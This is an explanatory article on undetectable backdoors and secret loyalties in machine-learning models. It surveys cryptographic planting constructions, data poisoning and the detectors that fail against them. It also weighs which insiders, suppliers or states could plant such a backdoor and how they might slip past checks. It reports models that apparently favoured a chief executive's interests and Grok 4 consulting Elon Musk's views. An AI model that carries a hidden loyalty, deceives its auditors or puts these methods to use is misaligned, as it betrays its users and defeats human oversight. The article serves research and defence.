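# Undetectable backdoors and secret loyalties when the planter is a real insider, supplier or developer

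## What do "backdoor", "undetectable" and "secret loyalty" mean?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret change the model's behaviour. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Security researchers have built and hunted backdoors for about a decade. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Work on secret loyalties is newer and grew out of the worry that someone with access to the most capable AI systems, perhaps the head of the company that makes them, could use them for private ends and, in the worst case, to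 take over a state.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program by hand, but a network gets its weights through training. The developer first draws the weights at random (random initialisation), then runs the network on many examples while a program adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. Two training runs on the same data from different random starts produce different weights but about the same skill, so there is no single correct set of weights to check a finished model against.

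An engineer who has a model's weights can compute its exact output for any one input, but is still far from knowing how it will behave in general. No single weight stands for a rule such as "approve if income exceeds 40,000". Where the network has something like that rule, it is spread over many weights, each of which also takes part in other computations. The engineer can't try every input either, because even a form with 300 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in about 10^90 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So people who test models check only a sample of inputs, and researchers who study models' internals recover only parts of the computation.

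### The bank and the loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a bank that hires a firm called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and returns a yes or a no. The bank tests it on applications it has held back, and the accuracy is as promised.

Snoogle, however, has built into the model a way to get any application approved. It can now run an illicit "profile-cleaning" business, telling customers for a fee which tiny details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount. An applicant whom the model would reject for a loan of 20,000 might be approved for 20,013.

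The backdoor is the hidden mechanism, and the trigger is the altered application that activates it. The backdoor key is the secret information Snoogle uses to work out the right alteration for each customer. Snoogle is the planter, the party who puts the backdoor into the model. The bank becomes an auditor when it checks the model for backdoors.

In much of the older security literature, a trigger is one fixed thing, such as a string of text or a pattern of pixels. Snoogle's key instead turns any customer's form into a trigger by changing it slightly. Whether Snoogle could keep its monopoly depends on the construction. In one that Goldwasser and colleagues give, customers who compare their cleaned profiles learn nothing that helps them clean another. In a second, a single cleaned profile is enough to reveal how to clean others.

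The bank's accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applicants almost never hit on a trigger by chance. If one in a trillion possible applications is a trigger, a million randomly chosen test applications have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one. The bank could also vary the digits on thousands of forms and look for sudden reversals in the decision, or examine the network's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether Snoogle could hide the backdoor from every method the bank might try.

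### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Security researchers who call a backdoor undetectable usually mean that existing detectors did not find it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of "handcrafted" backdoors, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had reported to leave no artifacts in the network. The evidence was that the backdoors beat the defences available at the time, and later defences may do better. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the field's history as a repeating cycle in which an attack such as BadNets is followed by a defence such as spectral signatures, and neither offers a guarantee.

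The cryptographic sense is stricter, and it concerns whole collections of models. It compares the models that the planter's procedure produces with a clean reference, which is the set of honestly made models an auditor compares a suspect model with. A test is any program that examines a model and either flags it or passes it. Its distinguishing advantage is how much more often it flags backdoored models than clean ones. A test that flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones has an advantage of 80 percentage points. A test that flags 30% of each has an advantage of zero and is worthless, even though it catches some backdoored models. A backdoor is undetectable when every efficient test has an advantage too close to zero to be useful.

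Here, a test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible backdoor key is not efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try.

Cryptographers argue that no efficient test can detect such a backdoor, including tests nobody has invented, by proving that any efficient detector could, with small additions, solve a mathematical problem that they believe no efficient program can solve. One of the constructions relies on the difficulty of finding the short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of very many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems.

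The guarantee therefore depends on the lattice problems being hard, which nobody has proved. People believe they are hard because long efforts to solve them have failed, so in a way the guarantee still rests on nobody having found a solution yet. The planter is still much safer with this kind of backdoor than with a handcrafted one. One clever new detector could expose a handcrafted backdoor, whereas an efficient detector for the lattice-based backdoor would be a major event in mathematics and would also put other people's encryption at risk.

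The two kinds of evidence also cover different models. An experiment can show that today's detectors fail on a large language model of the kind people use. The proof applies to every efficient detector, but only for the models analysed. The strongest guarantee in the 2022 work is for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

Whether a backdoor can be detected depends partly on how much of the model the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an online service. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect every weight. Security researchers often use these terms for the attacker's access, but here they describe the auditor's. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor with black-box access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient auditor with white-box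 access can.

Snoogle could use either kind. The first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier but is only black-box undetectable, so a bank that inspected the network's internals might notice a component that a loan model doesn't need. Their second construction works for a narrower class of models but remains undetectable under full inspection. The planter follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, giving them a pattern that no efficient program can detect without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoored models so close statistically to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell them apart.

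### Secret loyalty

A planter can corrupt only one kind of decision in a loan classifier, but much more in a model that writes software, drafts policy and acts on its own. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, without disclosure of this loyalty to operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. The principal need not be the planter. For example, an engineer at Snoogle could plant a loyalty to a foreign government that pays her.

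Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with an AI agent that also drafts lending rules and compares suppliers. If the agent were secretly loyal to Snoogle, it might find reasons to renew Snoogle's contract or be lenient with borrowers who have ties to the firm, without anyone having listed these favours in advance. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, distinguishes secret loyalties from standard backdoors by what the planter specifies. The planter of a standard backdoor decides during training what triggers it and what the model then does, while the planter of a loyalty supplies a goal and leaves the model to work out how to serve it in each situation. The categories overlap, since a planter can also make a loyalty that stays dormant until somebody enters a password.

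In law, economics and AI research, "principal" also has an innocent meaning, the person for whom an agent acts. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) treats loyalty to the principal as something AI agents have too little of. An agent that deals with other people on a user's behalf should stay on the user's side when the other party pushes back. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* proposes that companies that develop and deploy agents should have a legal duty of loyalty to users, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. Unlike this open loyalty, which the customer pays for, a secret loyalty is to somebody else, whom the customer does not know about.

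A secret loyalty is hidden, unlike open bias or disclosed company policy. If a chatbot plainly prefers one political party or often praises its maker's products, anyone can detect the bias by asking it questions and tabulating the replies. Many developers also publish a model spec, a document that sets out how their models should behave, which may tell the model to put the developer's wishes above the user's. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such loyalties, because people can see them and object.

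The line between a secret loyalty and a conflict of interest is not always clear. For example, a company might secretly train its shopping agent to steer customers towards business partners. Under the definition above, this is a secret loyalty with the company as principal, but most people would call it a conflict of interest and think of consumer law before coups.

The other distinction is between a loyalty that somebody planted and one that arose by accident. AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and most work on misalignment concerns goals that emerge from training without anyone wanting them. Favouritism can emerge this way too. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models from different laboratories recommended investments for a fictional company, where each project cost money at once and paid off later.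 The results suggest that the models leaned towards whatever served the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had planted that loyalty or instructed them to show it.

An observer may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which kind they are looking at. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If someone at the company had arranged it deliberately and kept it secret, the same transcripts would have been evidence of a secret loyalty.

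The origin matters because someone who plants a backdoor or loyalty on purpose can design it to get past an audit. If they know which tests the auditors run, they can keep reworking the model until it passes. But planters also have weaknesses. They need access to the training data or the weights, and may leave traces there. They risk their careers and liberty. They also want one specific result for one specific principal, so an auditor has a narrower target than anything that might have gone wrong. Kwon and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defence.

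In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group relies on advanced AI to seize power. Secret loyalties are one way to prepare for such a coup, since models that armies, ministries and AI companies believe are neutral could instead serve that person or group. Those models could also pass the loyalty on to any later models they help build or train, called successor models.

### The planter as a person

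In the 2022 theorems, the planter is a pair of algorithms. One produces the backdoored model and its key, and the other turns inputs into triggers. The only requirement is that the backdoored models be indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. The theorems don't include the planter's motive or coworkers.

In practice, the planter could be an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access to a developer's training systems, including executives. It could also be someone in the model supply chain, which covers the outside data, base models, software, hardware and services that go into a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes employees who might be recruited by a foreign intelligence service, driven by ideology or acting on a grievance. Severe legal penalties deter them to some degree, but their legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make them more likely to succeed if they try. The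 paper also says that executives at the leading AI companies may face unprecedented temptation or pressure when AI capabilities jump. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a motive for states, which could gain geopolitical leverage by subverting a widely used American model while the United States remained largely unaware of it.

At Snoogle, the engineer who plants the backdoor may not control the random numbers that the planter controls in the proof. A colleague may review her code. Somebody has to sell the cleaned profiles, and any of the buyers could talk. The proof covers only examinations of the model, not these risks. It also leaves out advantages that a real planter might have over an algorithm, such as the authority to choose the auditor. The remaining question is what changes when the theorem's adversary is a person with a job, a motive and colleagues.

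## What do the theorems prove, and what must the planter control?

Each theorem about undetectable backdoors assumes the planter has certain powers and proves that certain effects are then possible. In one, the planter needs only the finished model. In others, the planter can follow the customer's training instructions exactly but must supply the random numbers. Which real people could plant the backdoor depends on these assumptions, which the summary "backdoors are undetectable" omits.

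### The game between planter and auditor

Goldwasser and colleagues model backdoor planting with three algorithms. Train is the honest procedure, which takes labelled examples (such as old loan applications with the correct decisions) and returns a classifier. Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns both a classifier and a backdoor key. Activate takes the key and any input and returns a trigger, which is a nearby input on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The definition limits how far Activate may move an input, so rewriting a customer's whole application doesn't count as a success for Snoogle.

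Undetectability is a condition on Train and Backdoor together. Suppose a referee tosses a coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting model, but not the key, to an auditor, who must say which algorithm produced it. Blind guessing is right half the time, and an auditor with a distinguishing advantage of 0.12 is right 56% of the time. For a backdoor to count as undetectable, every efficient auditor's advantage must be negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n as the security parameter n grows. The planter chooses n, which works like key length in encryption.

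The auditor may know exactly how Backdoor works, except for the key and the random choices behind it. The definition covers every efficient test, including one written by somebody who has Backdoor's source code. Cryptographers insist on this because methods leak, and a planter can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked method. So if a whistleblower at Snoogle described a white-box undetectable method in full, the bank would have a reason to distrust the model but could not confirm the suspicion by examining the model.

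A backdoored model has to be about as accurate as an honest one, and its triggers have to be extremely rare among ordinary inputs, because otherwise measuring accuracy would reveal the backdoor. The definition also compares backdoored models only with the clean models produced by one particular Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among networks trained one way might be obvious among networks trained another way. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning, in which the planter adds altered examples to the training data, would usually fail to meet the definition, since existing tests can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

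### A signature checker beside the classifier

The most general of the 2022 results uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signing key, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages.

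The planter takes a finished classifier and adds a small network beside it that checks signatures. The combined model treats every input as a message followed by a signature. On ordinary inputs the signature part is meaningless, so the check fails and the model returns the original classifier's answer. When the check succeeds, the added network replaces that answer with the one the message specifies. The signing key is the backdoor key, and Activate signs the input.

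To do this, the planter only needs to be able to alter the finished model. They don't need the training data or any role in training, and the method works on any classifier. It relies on one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

An auditor who can only query the model must find an input on which it and the original disagree to tell the two apart. The proof is that every such input contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature. Even an auditor who reads all the weights can't find a trigger, but they can see the signature checker in the network, so the backdoor is only black-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some lattice-based checkers fit into four layers, so they would add no depth to a larger network. They think such a checker would look fairly natural, but they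 haven't proved that it would pass inspection.

This construction also protects Snoogle's monopoly, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The definition compares two outsiders who both have the full model. One can also ask the planter for any number of triggers, for any inputs they choose, and must then produce a new one. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help makes almost no difference to the chance of success. In the proof, the outsider without help replaces the model's verification key with their own and signs as many examples as they want, which teaches them whatever the planter's examples could have. Replacing the signature with a simple checksum would also give a backdoor that testers almost never trigger by accident, but anyone who read the checksum out of the weights could use it.

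The input has to be longer than the signature, which usually takes hundreds of bits or more. A photograph has plenty of spare digits, but a loan form with five fields has very few, so the bank example fits this theorem only if the real form is much longer.

### Backdoors made from random numbers

The main white-box undetectable construction is for networks built on random Fourier features, a technique that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. Such a network has one hidden layer, and each unit in it has a list of weights g, one for each number in the input x. The developer draws these weights from the standard normal distribution and never changes them. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the results to get ⟨g, x⟩, and outputs cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where b is another random number. Training only sets how much each unit's output counts towards a total. The network answers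 yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

The planter changes only the way of drawing g, and uses a distribution nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". It looks like the bell curve except along one secret direction, where the values bunch together around 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, like a stack of thin pancakes. The secret direction is the backdoor key. Adding the key to an input shifts ⟨g, x⟩ by almost exactly a whole number plus a half, in every unit at once. That turns each cosine through an odd number of half-circles, and for any whole number k

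cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + π(2k + 1)) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Every unit's output changes sign, so the total does too, and a no becomes a yes.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has an efficient detector. Given a batch of random vectors of unknown origin, they could use the vectors as hidden weights, finish the training and run the detector on the result to learn whether the vectors came from the bell curve or from the pancakes. By a 2021 theorem of Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, which Goldwasser and colleagues adapt, anyone who could tell the two apart efficiently could also solve hard lattice problems.

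This argument works for any training data and for any efficient way of setting the final weights, including methods designed to make classifiers hard to fool. The planter can even show the customer the random numbers, because they pass every efficient test. A bank that checked that Snoogle ran the prescribed training faithfully could still receive a backdoored model.

A companion result covers single-layer networks with ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The planter gives the random weights slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few input coordinates. Detecting the extra spread is a case of a problem called sparse PCA, whose difficulty rests on the conjecture that no efficient program can detect a hidden clique, a group of points all linked to one another, in a large random network of links. The guarantee is weaker than for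 the Fourier networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible in cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box constructions a proof of concept, because developers normally train all of a network's weights after initializing them randomly. A later paper, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, sets out to implement the Fourier construction in code. Working code can show that the signs flip in practice, but the guarantee of undetectability still comes from the 2022 proof.

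### Undetectable does not mean exclusive

Small, well-chosen changes to an input can make an ordinary classifier misclassify it. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, exist even when nobody has planted a backdoor. A backdoor key is therefore useful only if it lets its owner do something outsiders can't already do by searching for adversarial examples.

The Fourier backdoor does badly by this standard. Subtracting the original application from a single cleaned profile reveals the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report a deeper problem, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Outsiders who have never seen a trigger can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The 2022 work had presented the need for a secret key as one difference between backdoors and natural adversarial examples, but that difference doesn't hold for this construction, since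 attackers can fool the network without the key.

This is consistent with the theorem, which compares backdoored models with honest ones and doesn't address how easily outsiders can fool either. The theorem implies that the outsiders' method works about as well on honest models, since a method that worked only on backdoored ones could be used to detect them. The weakness must therefore lie in the networks themselves. If honest training produced networks that no outsider could fool, an undetectable backdoor in them would also be exclusive, at least until somebody saw a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a customer could then receive a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell it from a perfectly robust one.

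It makes little difference to the bank whether Snoogle or someone else does the cheating, but Snoogle can't charge much for a service that any competent programmer could offer. A planter who wants sole control therefore needs a guarantee that others can't use the backdoor, as well as undetectability. Of the 2022 constructions, only the signature backdoor provides one. That guarantee doesn't cover weaknesses already in the original classifier. If outsiders could fool it before the planter added the signature checker, they still can afterward.

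### Deep networks with a random first layer

Apart from extensions to language models, which need much heavier cryptography, the newer results are attempts to get beyond a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues do so for a class of deep networks and prove both undetectability and exclusivity.

Bogdanov and colleagues' networks must meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, which compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training never changes this table. This is an accepted way to compress data because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The later layers can learn freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an ordinary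 classifier would probably break the condition on the later layers, because it has to reduce its data to a few classes. Their demonstration uses an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists.

As with the Fourier backdoor, the planter controls only random numbers, here the table of them in the first layer. The key is a list of +1s and −1s, and the planter draws the table so that multiplying it by the key gives almost zero. Adding the key to any input therefore barely changes the model's output. This gives the planter colliding inputs, pairs of different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, but no way to steer the output to a chosen value. Such collisions could cause false matches or missed alarms in a system that compares images, but they wouldn't let Snoogle change a chosen applicant's no to a yes.

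Nobody can detect the planting because honest tables have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and when n is much larger than m, many of them happen to give almost zero. Finding one is hard, but the planter avoids the search by choosing the list first and building the table around it. The only difference is that this method produces tables with more possible keys slightly too often, and most of the proof shows that the number of keys hardly varies. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a key by brute force and still not know whether anybody had planted it.

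For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound on any auditor's advantage is √(m/n), or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. An auditor guessing the referee's coin flip would therefore be right at most about 55% of the time. That is poor detection, but 0.1 is not negligible by cryptographic standards. The bound is also roughly tight, because Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that achieves an advantage of this order. The test adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights and checks whether the sum is slightly too small.

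The planter's advantage is much larger. Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the key ever leaves. If the strength is above 1, the key's owner can bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can. The Fourier backdoor, measured by its own kind of adversarial example, scores below 1. In the deep networks, the strength grows like 2 to the power n/m, which is 2¹⁰⁰ here, or about 10³⁰. This must be divided by √(nm), which reduces it by a factor of 1,000. Each layer can also distort distances by a factor of up to 100 with one common setting of the units, so ten layers could reduce the strength by another factor of 10²⁰. That would leave a guaranteed strength of around 10⁷. At fourteen layers the guarantee would fall below 1, unless the first layer compressed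 the data more.

Unlike undetectability, this exclusivity depends on the assumption that lattice problems are hard. The proof shows only that efficient outsiders can't find anything comparable, since an outsider with unlimited computing power could search for a key. Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use, in which a developer shows the key, or proves that they have one, to establish that they trained the model.

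The experiments are small. The embedding model reduced each 784-pixel clothing image to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using its output reached about 89% accuracy. Depending on the settings, the planted pairs could be orders of magnitude closer together than other images of the same kind of clothing. But with those dimensions, the formula for the auditor's advantage gives about 0.57, which is too high to guarantee much secrecy, and Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact figure for later work. In separate trials on a single layer with 100 inputs, they estimated the strength at roughly a billion against the search methods they tried. They had planted those keys more strongly than the statistical theorem allows, and the claim that efficient tests would still miss them is a conjecture.

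### Models that somebody has already trained

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a supplier who takes an ordinary trained image classifier, alters it and posts it online, a case that none of the white-box results so far covers. The planter has full control of the weights but edits only the last few layers, the fully connected ones that turn the network's summary of an image into a decision. Adding a particular faint pattern to any image makes the network assign it to one class that the planter chose in advance. This backdoor is less flexible than the signature backdoor, and anyone who obtained the same image with and without the pattern could extract the pattern and reuse it.

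On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images with each of three network designs, and on over 99% with two of them. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues then ran three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of network and dataset. The detectors' mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, close to blind guessing.

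To cover all efficient detectors, the proof needs a clean reference to compare with the backdoored model. The Fourier theorem could use the bell curve as the reference for the planter's random weights, but nobody has a formula for the weights that ordinary training produces. Choudhary and colleagues instead construct a reference by adding a little random noise to some of the original trained network's weights. If the original network's margin is large enough on every input, the noise changes none of its answers, so the noisy versions are as clean as the original. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a faint hidden pattern, and telling it apart from the clean noisy versions is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues therefore argue that a sound detector, which must pass all the noisy versions, can't reliably flag the backdoored one.

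Eggen and colleagues object that the reference isn't a set of weights that would occur naturally. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the proof is right, the weights don't help an auditor tell whether a noisy model contains a trigger. But they may help an auditor tell whether anybody has tampered with them. If honest suppliers don't add such noise, finding it would be suspicious, and the theorem doesn't show that the noise is hard to find. An auditor who has a copy of the original network could compare its weights with the supplied ones.

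The loss of accuracy could also expose the backdoor. If the noise changed no answers, the noisy versions would score exactly as well as the original, so an auditor who knew the original's score could pick out a backdoored model that scored several points lower. The theorem applies in the limit as the layers grow ever wider, where this difference would have to disappear. It doesn't determine the auditor's advantage for a network of any particular size, so the figures measured on real networks have to be judged without it.

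Eggen and colleagues use a different method for modern image classifiers and claim less. A network that can distinguish cats from dogs must already have some internal direction that separates the two, and their planter amplifies such a direction instead of adding a random one. A trigger then makes the network classify an image of one class as another. The planter adds an extra layer before training, alters it afterwards and merges it into the output layer, so the final network has a standard design. The planter must control the training set-up and the weights, but needs only a small sample of images. The method borrows the spread-out weights of the 2022 ReLU construction, but the 2022 proof doesn't carry over because trained weights are not independent draws from a bell curve and the direction is no longer random. Eggen and colleagues show that detection requires distinguishing two unknown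 distributions of weights, which they conjecture is intractable in practice. They also assume that the auditor has no clean model for comparison.

| Result | What the planter controls | Models covered | Assumption | What the key allows | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Any classifier with long enough inputs | One-way functions exist | Any chosen answer after a small change to the input; seeing triggers doesn't help outsiders | Black-box, with proof |
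| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Random numbers for the hidden layer | One hidden layer of cosine units | Lattice problems are hard | Reversal of a decision; outsiders can do better without the key | White-box, with proof |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Random numbers for the hidden layer | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | A push of the output across the decision threshold | White-box, with proof but a weaker bound |
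| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, limited distortion and whole-number inputs | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for exclusivity | A second input with almost the same output | White-box, with proof even against unlimited computing; advantage of about √(m/n) remains |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a trained model | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard; the original decides by clear margins | One preset class for any image with the pattern | White-box, with proof against a noise-added reference |
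| Eggen and colleagues | The training set-up and the weights | Tested on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers | Two unknown weight distributions are hard to tell apart | A shift from one chosen class to another | White-box, as a conjecture |

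## Who could be the planter, and has anyone done it?

Researchers who study misalignment can object that the theorems assume an adversary, and ordinary training isn't one. It involves no plan to deceive, no random numbers chosen for a hidden purpose, and no secret key. A proof about what a cryptographer could hide on purpose may therefore have little bearing on what would end up hidden by accident in training.

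The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, ran into this problem when it compared backdoors to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that the analogy treats the training process as an adversary. An adversary without limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic.

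ARC models the problem as a game in which an attacker chooses an ordinary function and a backdoored one that agree on almost every input but differ on a trigger. A defender then receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker may choose the trigger, the defender can do no better than guess, because the attacker can take any two functions that rarely disagree and pick an input where they differ. So ARC's game picks the trigger at random before the attacker builds the backdoored function. A defender with unlimited computing power can then win, provided the two functions disagree rarely enough. An efficient defender can still lose, because under certain cryptographic assumptions the attacker can change the function at a single input and hide the change with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that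 its workings can't be read. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise.

The objection doesn't apply to a human planter, who can read the papers, pick the construction with the strongest proof and keep a key. The planter can choose the trigger too, so the rule that gives ARC's defender a chance becomes hard to justify. ARC is also somewhat hopeful because developers can watch the whole training process as well as the finished model, but that helps less when the planter is one of the people who run the training and write the logs.

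The objection still has some force because the proofs assume a planter who has perfect skill and the right access and who works alone. An employee could use the Fourier construction only at a company that trains networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, and the makers of large language models don't. Whether a real planter could use the theorems depends on what they control (the random numbers, the training procedure, the final weights or only the data) and on who could notice.

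### The candidates

An engineer on a training team may be able to reach the training pipelines, data and weights. *AI Integrity* points out that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to all three, and that their actions attract less attention within the organisation than an executive's do.

But the engineer's colleagues have evidence that the auditor in the theorems lacks. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record its error at each stage. According to *AI Integrity*, crude tampering such as adding noise to the weights would therefore show up as a sudden rise in the error. A more careful edit might not raise the error, but anyone who compared the released weights with the last saved copy would still see the change. The random numbers can be checked too, because computers normally generate them from a short starting number called a seed. If the team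 has recorded the seed, a colleague can regenerate the initial weights and check that they match. Gaussian pancakes pass every efficient statistical test, but they would fail this comparison unless the planter had also altered the generator.

Developers might not make the comparison, though. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and co-author of *AI Integrity*, writes in a separate essay that he wouldn't be surprised if they were moving too fast to run such checks.

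Few engineers are cryptographers, so one who held a grudge or was paid by an outsider would more likely tamper with the data for post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, than build a cryptographic backdoor. *AI Integrity* says that companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet, and that an insider can study the filters. None of the proofs of undetectability covers this kind of attack.

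A senior executive rarely edits weights, but has authority over the people who do. *AI Integrity* observes that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. But whoever carries out the executive's order becomes a witness, unless the executive can give the job to an AI system. One precedent in *AI Integrity* is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which worked much like a backdoor. The cars' software recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Many engineers must have known, but the scheme came to light after outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

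A data supplier controls much less. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can meet their standard because of a family of detectors called spectral defences. Poisoned examples share some feature that the network has learned to rely on. An auditor runs the training examples through the network, records its internal values, and finds the direction in which those values vary most. The poisoned examples tend to lie together at one end of that direction. Goldwasser and colleagues base their doubt on how well existing defences have done, and they don't prove that all poisoning leaves such a trace.

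A poisoner who falls short of the cryptographic standard may still escape detection. The spectral test needs the training data, which the buyer of a model seldom has. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. It also cites *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The supplier's main problem is lack of control, since outsiders who put text on the web can't be sure that it will survive the developer's filters, enter the training set or have the effect they want, and later training may undo that effect.

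A base-model supplier provides a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. It hands over finished weights, so it can use the signature construction on any suitable classifier, and the buyer has no earlier copy to compare. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged. A buyer would notice a model that couldn't learn anything, so a planter would presumably protect only the part containing the backdoor. Unlike Snoogle, the supplier runs an added risk if it publishes the weights, because thousands of strangers can then examine them and there is no proof that the signature construction would stay hidden under that inspection.

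Goldwasser and colleagues had a training-service provider in mind as the planter, and the theorems fit that case best. A client who only rents computing power can in principle demand proof that the provider ran the prescribed training, though the proof must also cover the random numbers used. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case of a client who buys expertise and so lets the provider decide what proper training is. Large AI developers are mostly like the first client, since they run their own code on rented machines.

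A state intelligence service that recruits an insider combines the insider's access with its own cryptographers, money and patience. But its staff and files also add people and records that could expose the operation. According to *AI Integrity*, the main restraint on states is the fear of being identified, which could lead to diplomatic consequences and retaliation.

A developer acting as a whole controls everything, including, in practice, the clean reference, since outsiders may have no honestly trained model from the same developer to compare against. Its weakness is that many employees would have to take part, keep quiet or fail to notice.

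| Planter | Random numbers | Training procedure | Final weights | Data | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single engineer | If they can change the code that draws them | In part | Sometimes | Often, especially for post-training | Code reviewers; colleagues with saved copies |
| Senior executive | Through others | Through others | Through others | Through others | Whoever carries out the order |
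| Data supplier | No | No | No | A part | The developer's data team |
| Base-model supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the buyer adapts the model | Yes | Its own staff; anyone who inspects the weights |
| Training-service provider | Yes, unless the client supplies them | Yes, unless the client can verify it | Yes | Only if it also chooses the data | Its own staff |
| State service with an insider | As the insider | As the insider | As the insider | As the insider, plus public text | The insider's colleagues; the service's own staff |
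| Developer as a body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its employees |

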